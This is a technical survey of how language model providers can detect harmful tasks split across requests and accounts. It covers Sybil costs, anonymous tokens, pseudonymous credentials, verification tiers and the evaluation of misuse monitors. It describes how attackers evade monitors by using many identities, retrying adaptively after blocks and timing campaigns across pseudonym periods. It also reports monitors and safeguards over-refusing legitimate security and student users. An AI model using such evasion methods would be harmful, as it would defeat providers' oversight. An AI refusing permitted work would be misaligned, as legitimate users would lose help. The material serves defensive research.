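A recent encoder from Liao and colleagues has a similar limit. With only 22 million parameters, it was better than much larger general-purpose encoders at finding earlier requests that serve the same hidden goal. Their example is a harmless robotics project split into questions about batteries, motors and sensors. A good search could group the three questions, but it couldn't show whether one person was building a robot or three people were each repairing something else.

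*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* is a preprint and shares its lead author with *TwinGate*. Deliberate unfairness to TwinGate is therefore unlikely, but related teams produced both the favourable and unfavourable results, and no outside group appears to have repeated either. Readers can check the proofs, which are short, but the measured rates need independent tests on real traffic.

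A monitor that attackers can defeat may still be worth running. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) points out that combining evidence across sessions forces an attacker to obtain more identities, ask fewer questions through each and coordinate the answers elsewhere. The essay writer, for example, might need four accounts instead of one. How much protection this gives depends on the price of an account.

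## Ways to restore linkage or make new identities costly

If accounts are cheap, someone who has split a task into four fragments can buy an account for each. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many. John Douceur of Microsoft analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with one another directly and no company registers them.

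Douceur asked how a computer on such a network could tell whether the strangers contacting it were really different. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, it can test whether each has some resource, such as enough computing power to solve a puzzle. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as

$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

participants, where the brackets mean rounding down. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers can take it one after another, the attacker reuses the same equipment each time and can create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because enough false members can vouch for more.

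A model provider can't tell on its own whether two accounts belong to different people. One person can pass a sign-up puzzle repeatedly, so the provider needs either evidence from an institution that knows the user, such as a government or a bank, or a sign-up requirement that uses something that an attacker can't reuse across accounts.

### Fees, deposits and rate limits

A cost doesn't have to reveal anything about the user, since people can pay with cash vouchers or other anonymous methods. If a new account costs $c$ and the attacker uses a new one for each of $n$ fragments, the campaign costs $nc$, while a harmless user pays $c$ once. The fee deters an attacker who values the result at $V$ only if

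$$nc > V.$$

If a four-question campaign is worth $1,000 to the attacker, each account would have to cost more than $250 to deter them, which would exclude most students. Fees work better against large operations. At $20 each, the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would have cost about $480,000.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for harmless users who can afford to put the money down. At 5% interest, tying up $250 for a year costs $12.50. But an attacker also gets the deposit back unless the provider detects misuse, and a harmless-looking fragment gives the provider no reason to keep the money. Each deposit the provider keeps by mistake costs a harmless user $250.

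Making new accounts expensive can also discourage attackers from experimenting. In Sun and colleagues' tests, an automated attacker that learned from which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan. Such learning would be more expensive if the service closed an account after a block and charged for the next one, but harmless users would also have to pay to reword a question that the monitor had wrongly blocked.

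A rate limit caps the number of requests from one identity in a given period. It slows anyone collecting answers in bulk, but four questions fit within any limit that ordinary users would tolerate.

### Tokens that hide who is asking

A service can enforce a payment or a limit without knowing which customer is asking. One way is to use blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. The issuer signs a token without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

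In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret.

1. The user's device chooses a random token $t$ and a random number $r$. It converts $t$ into a number $H(t)$ with a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and sends the issuer $b = H(t)\,r^e \bmod N$.
2. The issuer checks that the user has paid or passed some other test, then returns $b^d \bmod N$.
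3. The numbers are chosen so that this equals $H(t)^d\,r \bmod N$. The device divides by $r$ to obtain the signature $s = H(t)^d \bmod N$.
4. Later, the device gives $t$ and $s$ to the service, which checks that $s^e = H(t) \bmod N$ and that nobody has used $t$ before.

The issuer saw only $b$, and the random $r$ hides which token $b$ came from. Even if the issuer also runs the service, it can't use the signature to match a token to a purchase.

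Privacy Pass applies this idea on the web. It began as a way to spare people who browse anonymously from repeated CAPTCHAs, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standard in 2024. Apple and Cloudflare have deployed a version in which a device obtains tokens that let its user skip CAPTCHAs.

Rate-limiting nullifiers, which developers in the Ethereum community devised, add a penalty for exceeding a limit. Each member registers a value derived from a secret number $a_0$, usually with a deposit. In each period, the member's device computes a second number $a_1$ from $a_0$ and the period. For a message that hashes to $x$, it reveals

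$$y = a_0 + a_1 x$$

along with a tag derived from $a_1$, called the nullifier. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a registered member computed these values correctly without revealing which member. One point on a line doesn't reveal where the line starts. If the member sends a second message in the same period, the nullifier repeats and anyone can use the two points to calculate

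$$a_0 = \frac{y_1 x_2 - y_2 x_1}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

The network can then remove the member and take the deposit. Systems that allow several messages per period give each message slot its own line, so members reveal their secret only if they reuse a slot. Waku, a peer-to-peer messaging network, uses this method against spam.

In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin propose using these nullifiers to pay for language models. A user would make one deposit and then send many requests, each with a proof that the deposit covers it. The provider would know that someone had paid but couldn't link requests to the depositor or to one another. If the user broke the provider's rules, the provider could destroy a separate deposit but not keep it. Anonymising proxies, by contrast, already operate. Pham and colleagues list several, including OpenAnonymity, and note that customers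 have to trust such services not to mishandle their prompts.

These tools can limit how much anyone uses a service, but they don't help a monitor detect decomposition. They make each customer's requests unlinkable, so four questions with four valid tokens look the same whether they came from one person or four. The second deposit doesn't help either, because no single fragment breaks a rule.

### A pseudonym for one service and one month

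Other credentials deliberately make some requests linkable. The holder uses a pseudonym that stays the same within one service for a fixed period, then changes. For a student called Maya who uses the tutoring service, this could work as follows:

1. Maya proves to an issuer, such as her school, that she is a student who doesn't yet have a credential.
2. Her device chooses a secret number $k$, and the issuer signs it blindly. The issuer knows Maya's name but not $k$.
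3. When she asks a question in October, her device computes the pseudonym $p = F(k, \text{tutoring service}, \text{October})$. The function $F$ always gives the same result for the same inputs, but its results look random to anyone without $k$.
4. The device sends $p$ with a zero-knowledge proof that an approved issuer signed the number behind it.
5. The service checks the proof and stores the question under $p$. In November, Maya's pseudonym changes.

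Suppose Maya is the essay writer and sends each question through a different network connection.

| Request | Connection | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| What did engineers of the 1930s assume? | A | 7F3A |
| How did the bridge's deck move? | B | 7F3A |
| Explain flutter (physics student) | C | 91BE |
| Explain flutter | D | 7F3A |
| How did designs change afterwards? | E | 7F3A |

The monitor can group the four requests from 7F3A and block the last one if it detects that the answers would complete an essay. It can still answer the physics student, who asks the same question under a different pseudonym. It never receives Maya's name, and she would have a different pseudonym on another service.

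If pseudonyms change every 30 days, a three-day campaign that starts on a random day has about a 7% chance of spanning two pseudonyms, because only a start on day 29 or 30 carries it into the next period. Someone who knows the schedule could split a campaign deliberately by sending two questions on the last day of October and two on the first of November. Longer periods make this harder but give the service a longer history of each harmless user.

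The design also relies on the issuer to give each person only one credential, which makes it the trusted authority in Douceur's sense. If the service accepts four issuers that don't compare records, Maya may be able to get four pseudonyms. People can also lend or sell their credentials. Several people who each ask one question can still pool the answers.

Some identity systems can give a person a different pseudonym for each service. Germany's national identity card does this, and World ID gives people who have had their irises scanned a separate code for each application. An application could put one of these pseudonyms in OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard identifier field, but those fields don't require proof that the pseudonym is valid, so the provider would have to trust the application to have checked it.

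### Identifiers that applications pass on

The simplest way to link a user's requests is for the application to send its own identifier for that user. Anthropic tells developers to use an opaque value and leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Microsoft lets applications on Azure, its cloud platform, add information about the end user and the application, which helps staff investigate security alerts.

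Relays can preserve this link. OpenRouter asks its customers for a stable identifier for each end user and uses it to create a scrambled identity for providers that require one. If a customer sends no identifier, all its users share one identity with the provider, so blocking one user can affect the others.

For harmless users, an identifier mainly creates a history of their requests, but it can also make enforcement less severe. OpenAI can delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, then release it if the checks find nothing. Its identifiers don't carry over between interfaces, so a developer who sends one with text requests must also send the same value with image and voice requests, or the user's history splits.

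OpenAI recommends hashing users' email addresses, but anyone who already has an address can compute the same hash and look for a match. An application can prevent this by including its own secret key in the hash. The same person then has a different identifier in each application, which protects privacy but also prevents the provider from linking a campaign split between applications.

Anthropic's user profiles, which are in beta, can hold much more, including a customer's country, sign-up date, and hashed name and email address, according to *Create User Profile*. A platform can also state whether a profile represents an individual end user or a company that buys resold access, which could help a monitor avoid treating a company's traffic as one person's. Every detail is optional, though, and *User Profiles* states that Anthropic doesn't verify any of them, so a dishonest reseller can invent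 a new customer for every request.

Anthropic offers a partial remedy. The platform can send a customer a link to Anthropic's Verification Portal, and the profile then records whether Anthropic has approved that customer for a particular programme. The platform can't declare this approval itself.

### Verified accounts and tiered access

OpenAI advises developers to require users to log in, possibly through an existing Google, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. A credit card gives the payment company the user's name, but requiring one excludes people who don't have one.

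Providers can limit stricter checks to the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, included automated identity verification for individuals. It added further tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

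Anthropic now also has a tiered programme, the *Cyber Verification Program*. Its three levels place progressively fewer restrictions on security work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks and analysing malware | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
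| Default limit on users | None for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some of the conditions require work that an attacker can't easily reuse for another identity. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Setting up several such firms would take time and money, but a genuine new firm also has to wait. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

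OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI's most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Customers may not resell access or relay requests for others, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

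There is less evidence for similar programmes in biology. OpenAI has a special access programme for beneficial life sciences work that needs a less restricted service, and it may restrict identifiers associated with risky biological or chemical activity. Its developer documentation lacks the detail available for the cyber programmes.

Verification can help a monitor even if it never identifies an attacker. Sun and colleagues' ideal monitor needed far fewer blocks when harmless users belonged to recognisable groups. A verified security team is such a group, so the provider can answer the team's sensitive questions and refuse the same questions from unknown accounts.

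Identity checks work only for help that the provider is willing to restrict. Someone who splits a harmful task into requests that are each open to unverified users never has to pass the check. Restricting more topics would catch more of these requests, but many more people would have to identify themselves. A verified person can also misuse their access or pass the answers on.

Safeguards already burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks that banks run on customers and observes that offensive security research can no longer come from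 an anonymous account.

### Sharing signals between providers

A provider that verifies a user's identity still can't see the requests that user sends to other providers. Providers would have to compare information such as payment details, network addresses or hashed email addresses to detect a campaign split between them. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but this is different from pooling their customers' request histories.

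Two companies can use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. For example, they could check whether they had both banned the same payment card. The method wouldn't link the accounts of someone who used a different card and email address at each company, and it can't find a campaign that neither company had noticed.

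Sharing warnings between providers also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a security researcher and others act on the warning, the researcher may lose access to every major model. Providers can limit the damage by sharing evidence instead of verdicts, setting an expiry date on each warning, and telling the others when an appeal succeeds.

### Limiting what people can combine

A provider can also leave identities unlinked and instead make its answers less useful to someone who pools them across identities. Sun and colleagues list several ways to do this, including scoped authorisation, delayed verification and control over how people use outputs.

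Scoped authorisation permits a particular kind of work in a particular setting. Anthropic explains that, in its developer console, an approved programme applies only to the workspaces the customer assigns it to. By default, Anthropic's cyber programme covers only the customer's own systems and independent bug research, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs separate approval.

A service could enforce the scope with restricted tools. A security agent might run only inside the provider's test environment and connect only to systems that the customer has shown it controls, for example by placing a code on the website. This would address the false claims of ownership that Cisco Talos found in attackers' logs. But legitimate researchers sometimes study systems they don't control, and any text the tool returns can leave the environment.

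Controlled release restricts the answer. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a security firm's staff may use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client can't send prompts or see the model's raw output, and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for products that let customers use defensive functions without directing the model, but not yet for products in which customers can prompt it freely.

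Simpler applications can use fixed choices. OpenAI suggests letting users pick from a validated list where possible and returning answers from approved material instead of generating new ones. The tutoring service could offer short, prepared explanations of flutter and give feedback on a student's own draft. The essay writer would have less text to paste together, though the facts would still help. Other students could no longer ask unusual questions.

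With delayed verification, the service would answer most requests at once but ask for further evidence before releasing particularly sensitive information. Most users would stay anonymous. But the service would have to recognise the sensitive information, and an honest user with an urgent problem might not be able to wait.

### Objections to identifying users

People have good reasons to use a model anonymously. A journalist may need help understanding documents from a confidential source, and a patient may want to ask about an illness without their employer finding out. Someone without legal status may need to ask about immigration law. A verified account connects these questions to a legal name. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of sensitive conversations that, in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that." Detecting decomposition adds to the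 risk because the monitor has to store everyone's ordinary questions.

Identity checks also exclude people. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government document with a photograph, and sometimes a live selfie. It rejects digital identity cards, photocopies, student cards and temporary paper documents. A refugee whose only document is a temporary paper permit would fail, as would anyone with no official document.

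Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity during a routine integrity check, as well as for its cyber programme. This weakens the reply from supporters of verification that most people never need it, even though Anthropic says that ordinary secure programming doesn't require the programme. A limit on verification protects anonymous users only if the provider keeps to it when new risks appear.

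Another reply is to have a third party store the documents instead of the model provider. Persona, the company that checks identities for Anthropic, holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them and uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations. It can still view the records through Persona when necessary, for example to review an appeal. This arrangement reduces the number of copies someone could steal, but the account is still tied to a real person.

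Pseudonymous credentials answer the objection better because no single organisation needs both the user's name and their questions. A press association could vouch for journalists, and a clinic or refugee charity could vouch for people without standard documents. But each additional independent issuer may give an attacker another pseudonym. Even under a pseudonym, a month of questions can identify the writer through the facts they contain or the kind of text matching that Pham and colleagues tested.

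Permanent bans are harder to reconcile with privacy. If pseudonyms change every month, a banned user can return under the next one. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let users prove they aren't on a block list without revealing who they are, but the service has to keep the list for as long as the bans last. A temporary ban leaves less of a record and does less harm if the monitor was wrong, but it eventually lets some users return who will attempt misuse again.

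## Testing a monitor and deciding what it may do

Credentials, fees and verified accounts change which requests a provider can link, and a monitor that works with one kind of linkage may fail with another. Testers therefore have to say which kind they assume. The procedure below mostly follows the one Sun and colleagues used in their work on unlinkable identities.

### A test in six steps

1. State what the monitor groups requests by, and give evidence that each group corresponds to one actor. "By account" is a good answer only if the provider has checked how often people share or resell accounts. If nobody knows how harmless users divide into groups, try several arrangements. Sun and colleagues replayed the same harmless requests under four, from a new group for every workflow to one stable group per operation.
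2. Replay the traffic in order of arrival, so that the monitor decides on each request before it receives the next. A blocked answer never reaches the simulated attacker, but the request stays in the monitor's history. Fill the store to a realistic level first, because a nearly empty one offers few chances for a false match.
3. Choose thresholds on separate tasks, then freeze them. Sun and colleagues divided 82 families of related tasks into 30 for training monitors, 20 for attackers to practise on, 12 for setting thresholds and 20 for the final test. If a frozen threshold exceeded the limit on false blocks, they reported the excess and did not adjust it.
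4. Include both ordinary traffic and matched controls, and report their false positive rates separately.
5. Repeat the test with attackers who use new identities and try again after a block. Count the accounts and requests they use, since these are the attackers' costs. Keep the wordings reserved for retries out of the matched controls.
6. Report memory, latency and cost at the same settings as the detection results. A looser threshold may catch more campaigns only because it sends more requests to a slow model. The delay for the slowest 1% of requests says more about this than the average does.

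The fourth step matters because a combined rate can hide the people a monitor harms most. If matched controls make up a share $\pi$ of harmless requests, the overall false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \pi\,\text{FPR}_{\text{matched}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

With $\pi = 0.1\%$, a monitor could refuse every physics student who asks about flutter and nobody else, and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.1%.

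Replaying the same tasks in a different order doesn't enlarge the sample. If a monitor detects 76% of 50 independent campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 88%. The interval is wider if the campaigns are related. Sun and colleagues calculated their intervals from 19 clusters of similar tasks, regardless of how many times they had replayed the tasks.

Checking that the monitor works at all is also worthwhile. Pramod and colleagues ran one language model with a setting that made it use up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score. Its AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing, and rose to 0.967 after they changed the setting. The fault was visible without labelled data, because the number of distinct scores had fallen from 303 to 10.

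### Three measures that can disagree

A test can measure the share of fragments blocked, the share of campaigns interrupted, or the number of answers released before the first block. Suppose two monitors are each tested on ten campaigns of four fragments. Monitor A blocks only the last fragment of every campaign. Monitor B blocks every fragment of five campaigns and misses the other five campaigns entirely.

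| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments blocked | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Campaigns interrupted | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average answers released before the first block | 3 | 2 |

B does better on the first and third measures, but A interrupts twice as many campaigns. A prevents all ten tasks if the first three answers are useless without the fourth. But B may prevent more harm if partial results are useful, as three quarters of an essay might be.

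The average for B counts all four answers in each missed campaign. It would be zero if it covered only the campaigns B caught, so a published detection time means little unless the report says how it counts missed campaigns. Some steps also matter more than others. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a standard monitor typically caught attacks split within one conversation while the agent was still gaining access. By the time it caught attacks spread across separate contexts, the agents could have carried out nearly the whole exploit.

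False positive rates are also reported in different units. TwinGate's rate of under 0.2% is per request, while the online monitor's 4.3% is the share of conversations with at least one refusal. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would produce at least one false positive in 3.9% of 20-request conversations, so the two systems may be similarly disruptive.

### Why rare campaigns make most blocks mistakes

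Take a million requests that include 20 campaigns, and a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.2% and a campaign recall of 0.76, close to the figures that Sun and colleagues reported for TwinGate. It blocks about 2,000 harmless requests and interrupts about 15 campaigns. In general, for $N$ harmless requests, $C$ campaigns, a false positive rate $f$ and a recall $r$, the number of harmless blocks per interrupted campaign is

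$$\frac{Nf}{Cr}.$$

| Campaigns per million requests | Harmless requests blocked | Campaigns interrupted | Harmless blocks per interrupted campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 15.2 | About 130 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | About 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.15 | About 13,000 |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to detecting computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and argued that the false alarm rate limits such a system. It limits this monitor too. With 20 campaigns, raising recall from 76% to 100% reduces the harmless blocks per interrupted campaign only from 130 to 100, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% reduces them to 13.

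The monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0015% to block only one harmless request for each campaign it interrupts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing the monitor on about 200,000 independent harmless requests without a single false positive.

A benchmark can hide this problem because its designers choose how many harmful examples to include. Precision, and any score that includes it, improves as harmful examples become more common. Pramod and colleagues therefore set a limit on false positives and measure how many harmful cases a monitor catches within it, rather than using F1.

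### The unified misuse monitoring benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies tested monitors on different attacks and used different scoring methods. It covers decomposition and prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches an AI agent through something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitors differ in how much of the transcript they read, at which messages they give a score, and whether they judge the content of the conversation or the agent's own actions.

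| Part of the benchmark | Transcripts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 harmful tasks in steps and 583 harmless ones |
| Mixed decomposition | 582 | The harmful tasks with harmless requests inserted |
| Refusals | 1,644 | Copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at one of three points |
| Prompt injection | 2,828 | 1,881 in which the agent obeys the instruction and 947 in which it doesn't |

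The researchers tested 14 prompted monitors and three set-ups of specialised guard models. They also tested the three main designs on other language models, though not every design on every model. The next table gives results for Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters. A monitor's first flag is timely if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the goal. Except in the fourth column, each figure uses the threshold that gave the best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

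| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: timely | Timely, threshold set beforehand | Injection: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 62.4% |
| Whole transcript, judging content | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | No usable threshold |
| Whole transcript, judging the latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 94.9% |
| Extracted quotes from the transcript | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% |

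On decomposition, a monitor that read the whole transcript had a higher AUC than one that read a single message, for all nine language models that ran both. The monitor that judged content flagged the largest number of harmful transcripts, but usually too early. This is partly an artefact of scoring, because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its timely flags from 16.6% to 41.0%.

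Other early alarms were arguably reasonable. Of 21 that the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message the agent had not yet sent. The labels exclude preparation, but a provider might still want the warning.

The fourth column shows why thresholds should be set on separate data. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand, the monitor that judged the latest action made half as many timely flags, fell behind the monitor that read a single message, and flagged 13% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%. The separate set for decomposition contained only 58 harmless transcripts, which probably explains some of this instability.

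On prompt injection, the monitor that judged content did barely better than chance (AUC 0.52), because the harmless transcripts also contain the injected instruction and differ only in the agent's response. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, this monitor still flagged 82 to 99% of the transcripts on the models with a usable threshold, and it often scored the refusal itself as highly suspicious. Monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of these transcripts on most models, because an earlier step had already triggered them.

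A 10% limit is also generous. With Gemma 4 and a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of main design and attack type had no usable threshold because too many harmless transcripts received the highest scores.

Gemma 4 also generated the simulated transcripts, so they may be easier or stranger than real ones. Claude Opus 5 labelled where harm began in the decomposition transcripts. A second model chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 cases, so small differences in timeliness are hard to trust.

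The benchmark's main limitation for a provider with unreliable accounts is that every transcript already contains the whole task, so it tests whether a monitor can understand a complete record but not whether the provider could assemble one.

### Choosing a response

A provider also has to decide what to do when a monitor flags a request. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is a fragment, $b$ the harm that a response prevents if it is, and $c$ the harm that the response does to the user if it isn't. The response is worthwhile if

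$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the provider judges that withholding a fragment's answer prevents 200 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request causes, it should refuse when $p$ is above about 0.5%. With 20 campaigns per million requests and one correct block in each interrupted campaign, about 0.75% of blocks are correct, so refusal is narrowly justified. With two campaigns per million, 0.08% of blocks are correct, which is too low to justify refusal.

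Banning the user fails this test when accounts don't reliably identify people. A person with spare accounts loses little, so $b$ is close to zero, while everyone who shares a banned login or relay key loses access, so $c$ is large. The required confidence therefore approaches 100%. A monitor can't reach that without trustworthy identities, which leaves five milder responses.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Confidence needed |
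|---|---|---|
| Answer, then send to human review | A stranger reads the request | Low, if reviewers have time |
| Delay the answer for a slower check | A wait | Low |
| Answer less specifically | Missing detail | Moderate |
| Ask for verification | Loss of anonymity, or of the answer | Moderate, and higher where many users can't verify |
| Refuse this request | No answer | High, unless the possible harm is extreme |

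A delay helps only if something can change during it, such as a larger model finishing its review or a related request arriving. Verification can add evidence from outside the request stream. Staffing limits human review. At five minutes per request, reviewing 2,015 flagged requests a day would take 168 hours of work, enough to fill an eight-hour day for 21 people.

### Appeals and deliberate false blocks

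People without accounts can still appeal if each refusal comes with a reference code. A reviewer who finds a mistake should also correct the stored verdict. Otherwise, in a design like TwinGate, the next person to ask the same question would also be blocked.

Appeals can correct a monitor that misunderstood a question, but they help matched controls less. The physics student and the essay writer could send identical appeals about identical questions, so the reviewer would need outside evidence or a rule that covers both. Many people won't appeal, so the provider should also review a random sample of blocks to estimate how many are wrong.

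Another risk of a shared history is that one person's requests can affect the answers other people receive. Someone might associate a harmless subject with suspicious activity so that the service refuses ordinary users who ask about it. If the monitor treats separate accounts as independent evidence, a person with many accounts could make the association look stronger.

TwinGate's overall false positive rate hardly changed when Sun and colleagues tried this, but an attack on a narrow subject could succeed without changing that rate much. If the targeted questions were 0.01% of harmless traffic, blocking all of them would raise the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Testers should therefore measure the rate on the targeted subject separately. A provider can limit the damage by making stored blocks expire and by requiring human review before one block can affect many later requests.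 It should also never penalise an account because of what other accounts asked.

### Matching the design to the available identity data

The design a provider can justify, and what it can claim from a test, depend on how well it can link requests.

| Identity data | Defensible design | Claim that tests can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable accounts | Check each request and review each account's history, with suspension only after human review | The monitor interrupts a stated share of campaigns within one account, at a stated rate of false alarms. Pooling between people remains untested. |
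| Partial linkage | Keep a history for each linkable group, search for related activity across groups, and escalate a few cases for verification or review | Detection reaches a stated level under each grouping tested, for attackers with a stated number of new identities and retries. |
| No reliable linkage | Check each request, restrict a few extremely dangerous kinds of help, and use global history to find repetition and prioritise review | The monitor recognises certain kinds of help or repeated activity, and blocks a stated share of matched controls. It doesn't identify who will combine the answers. |
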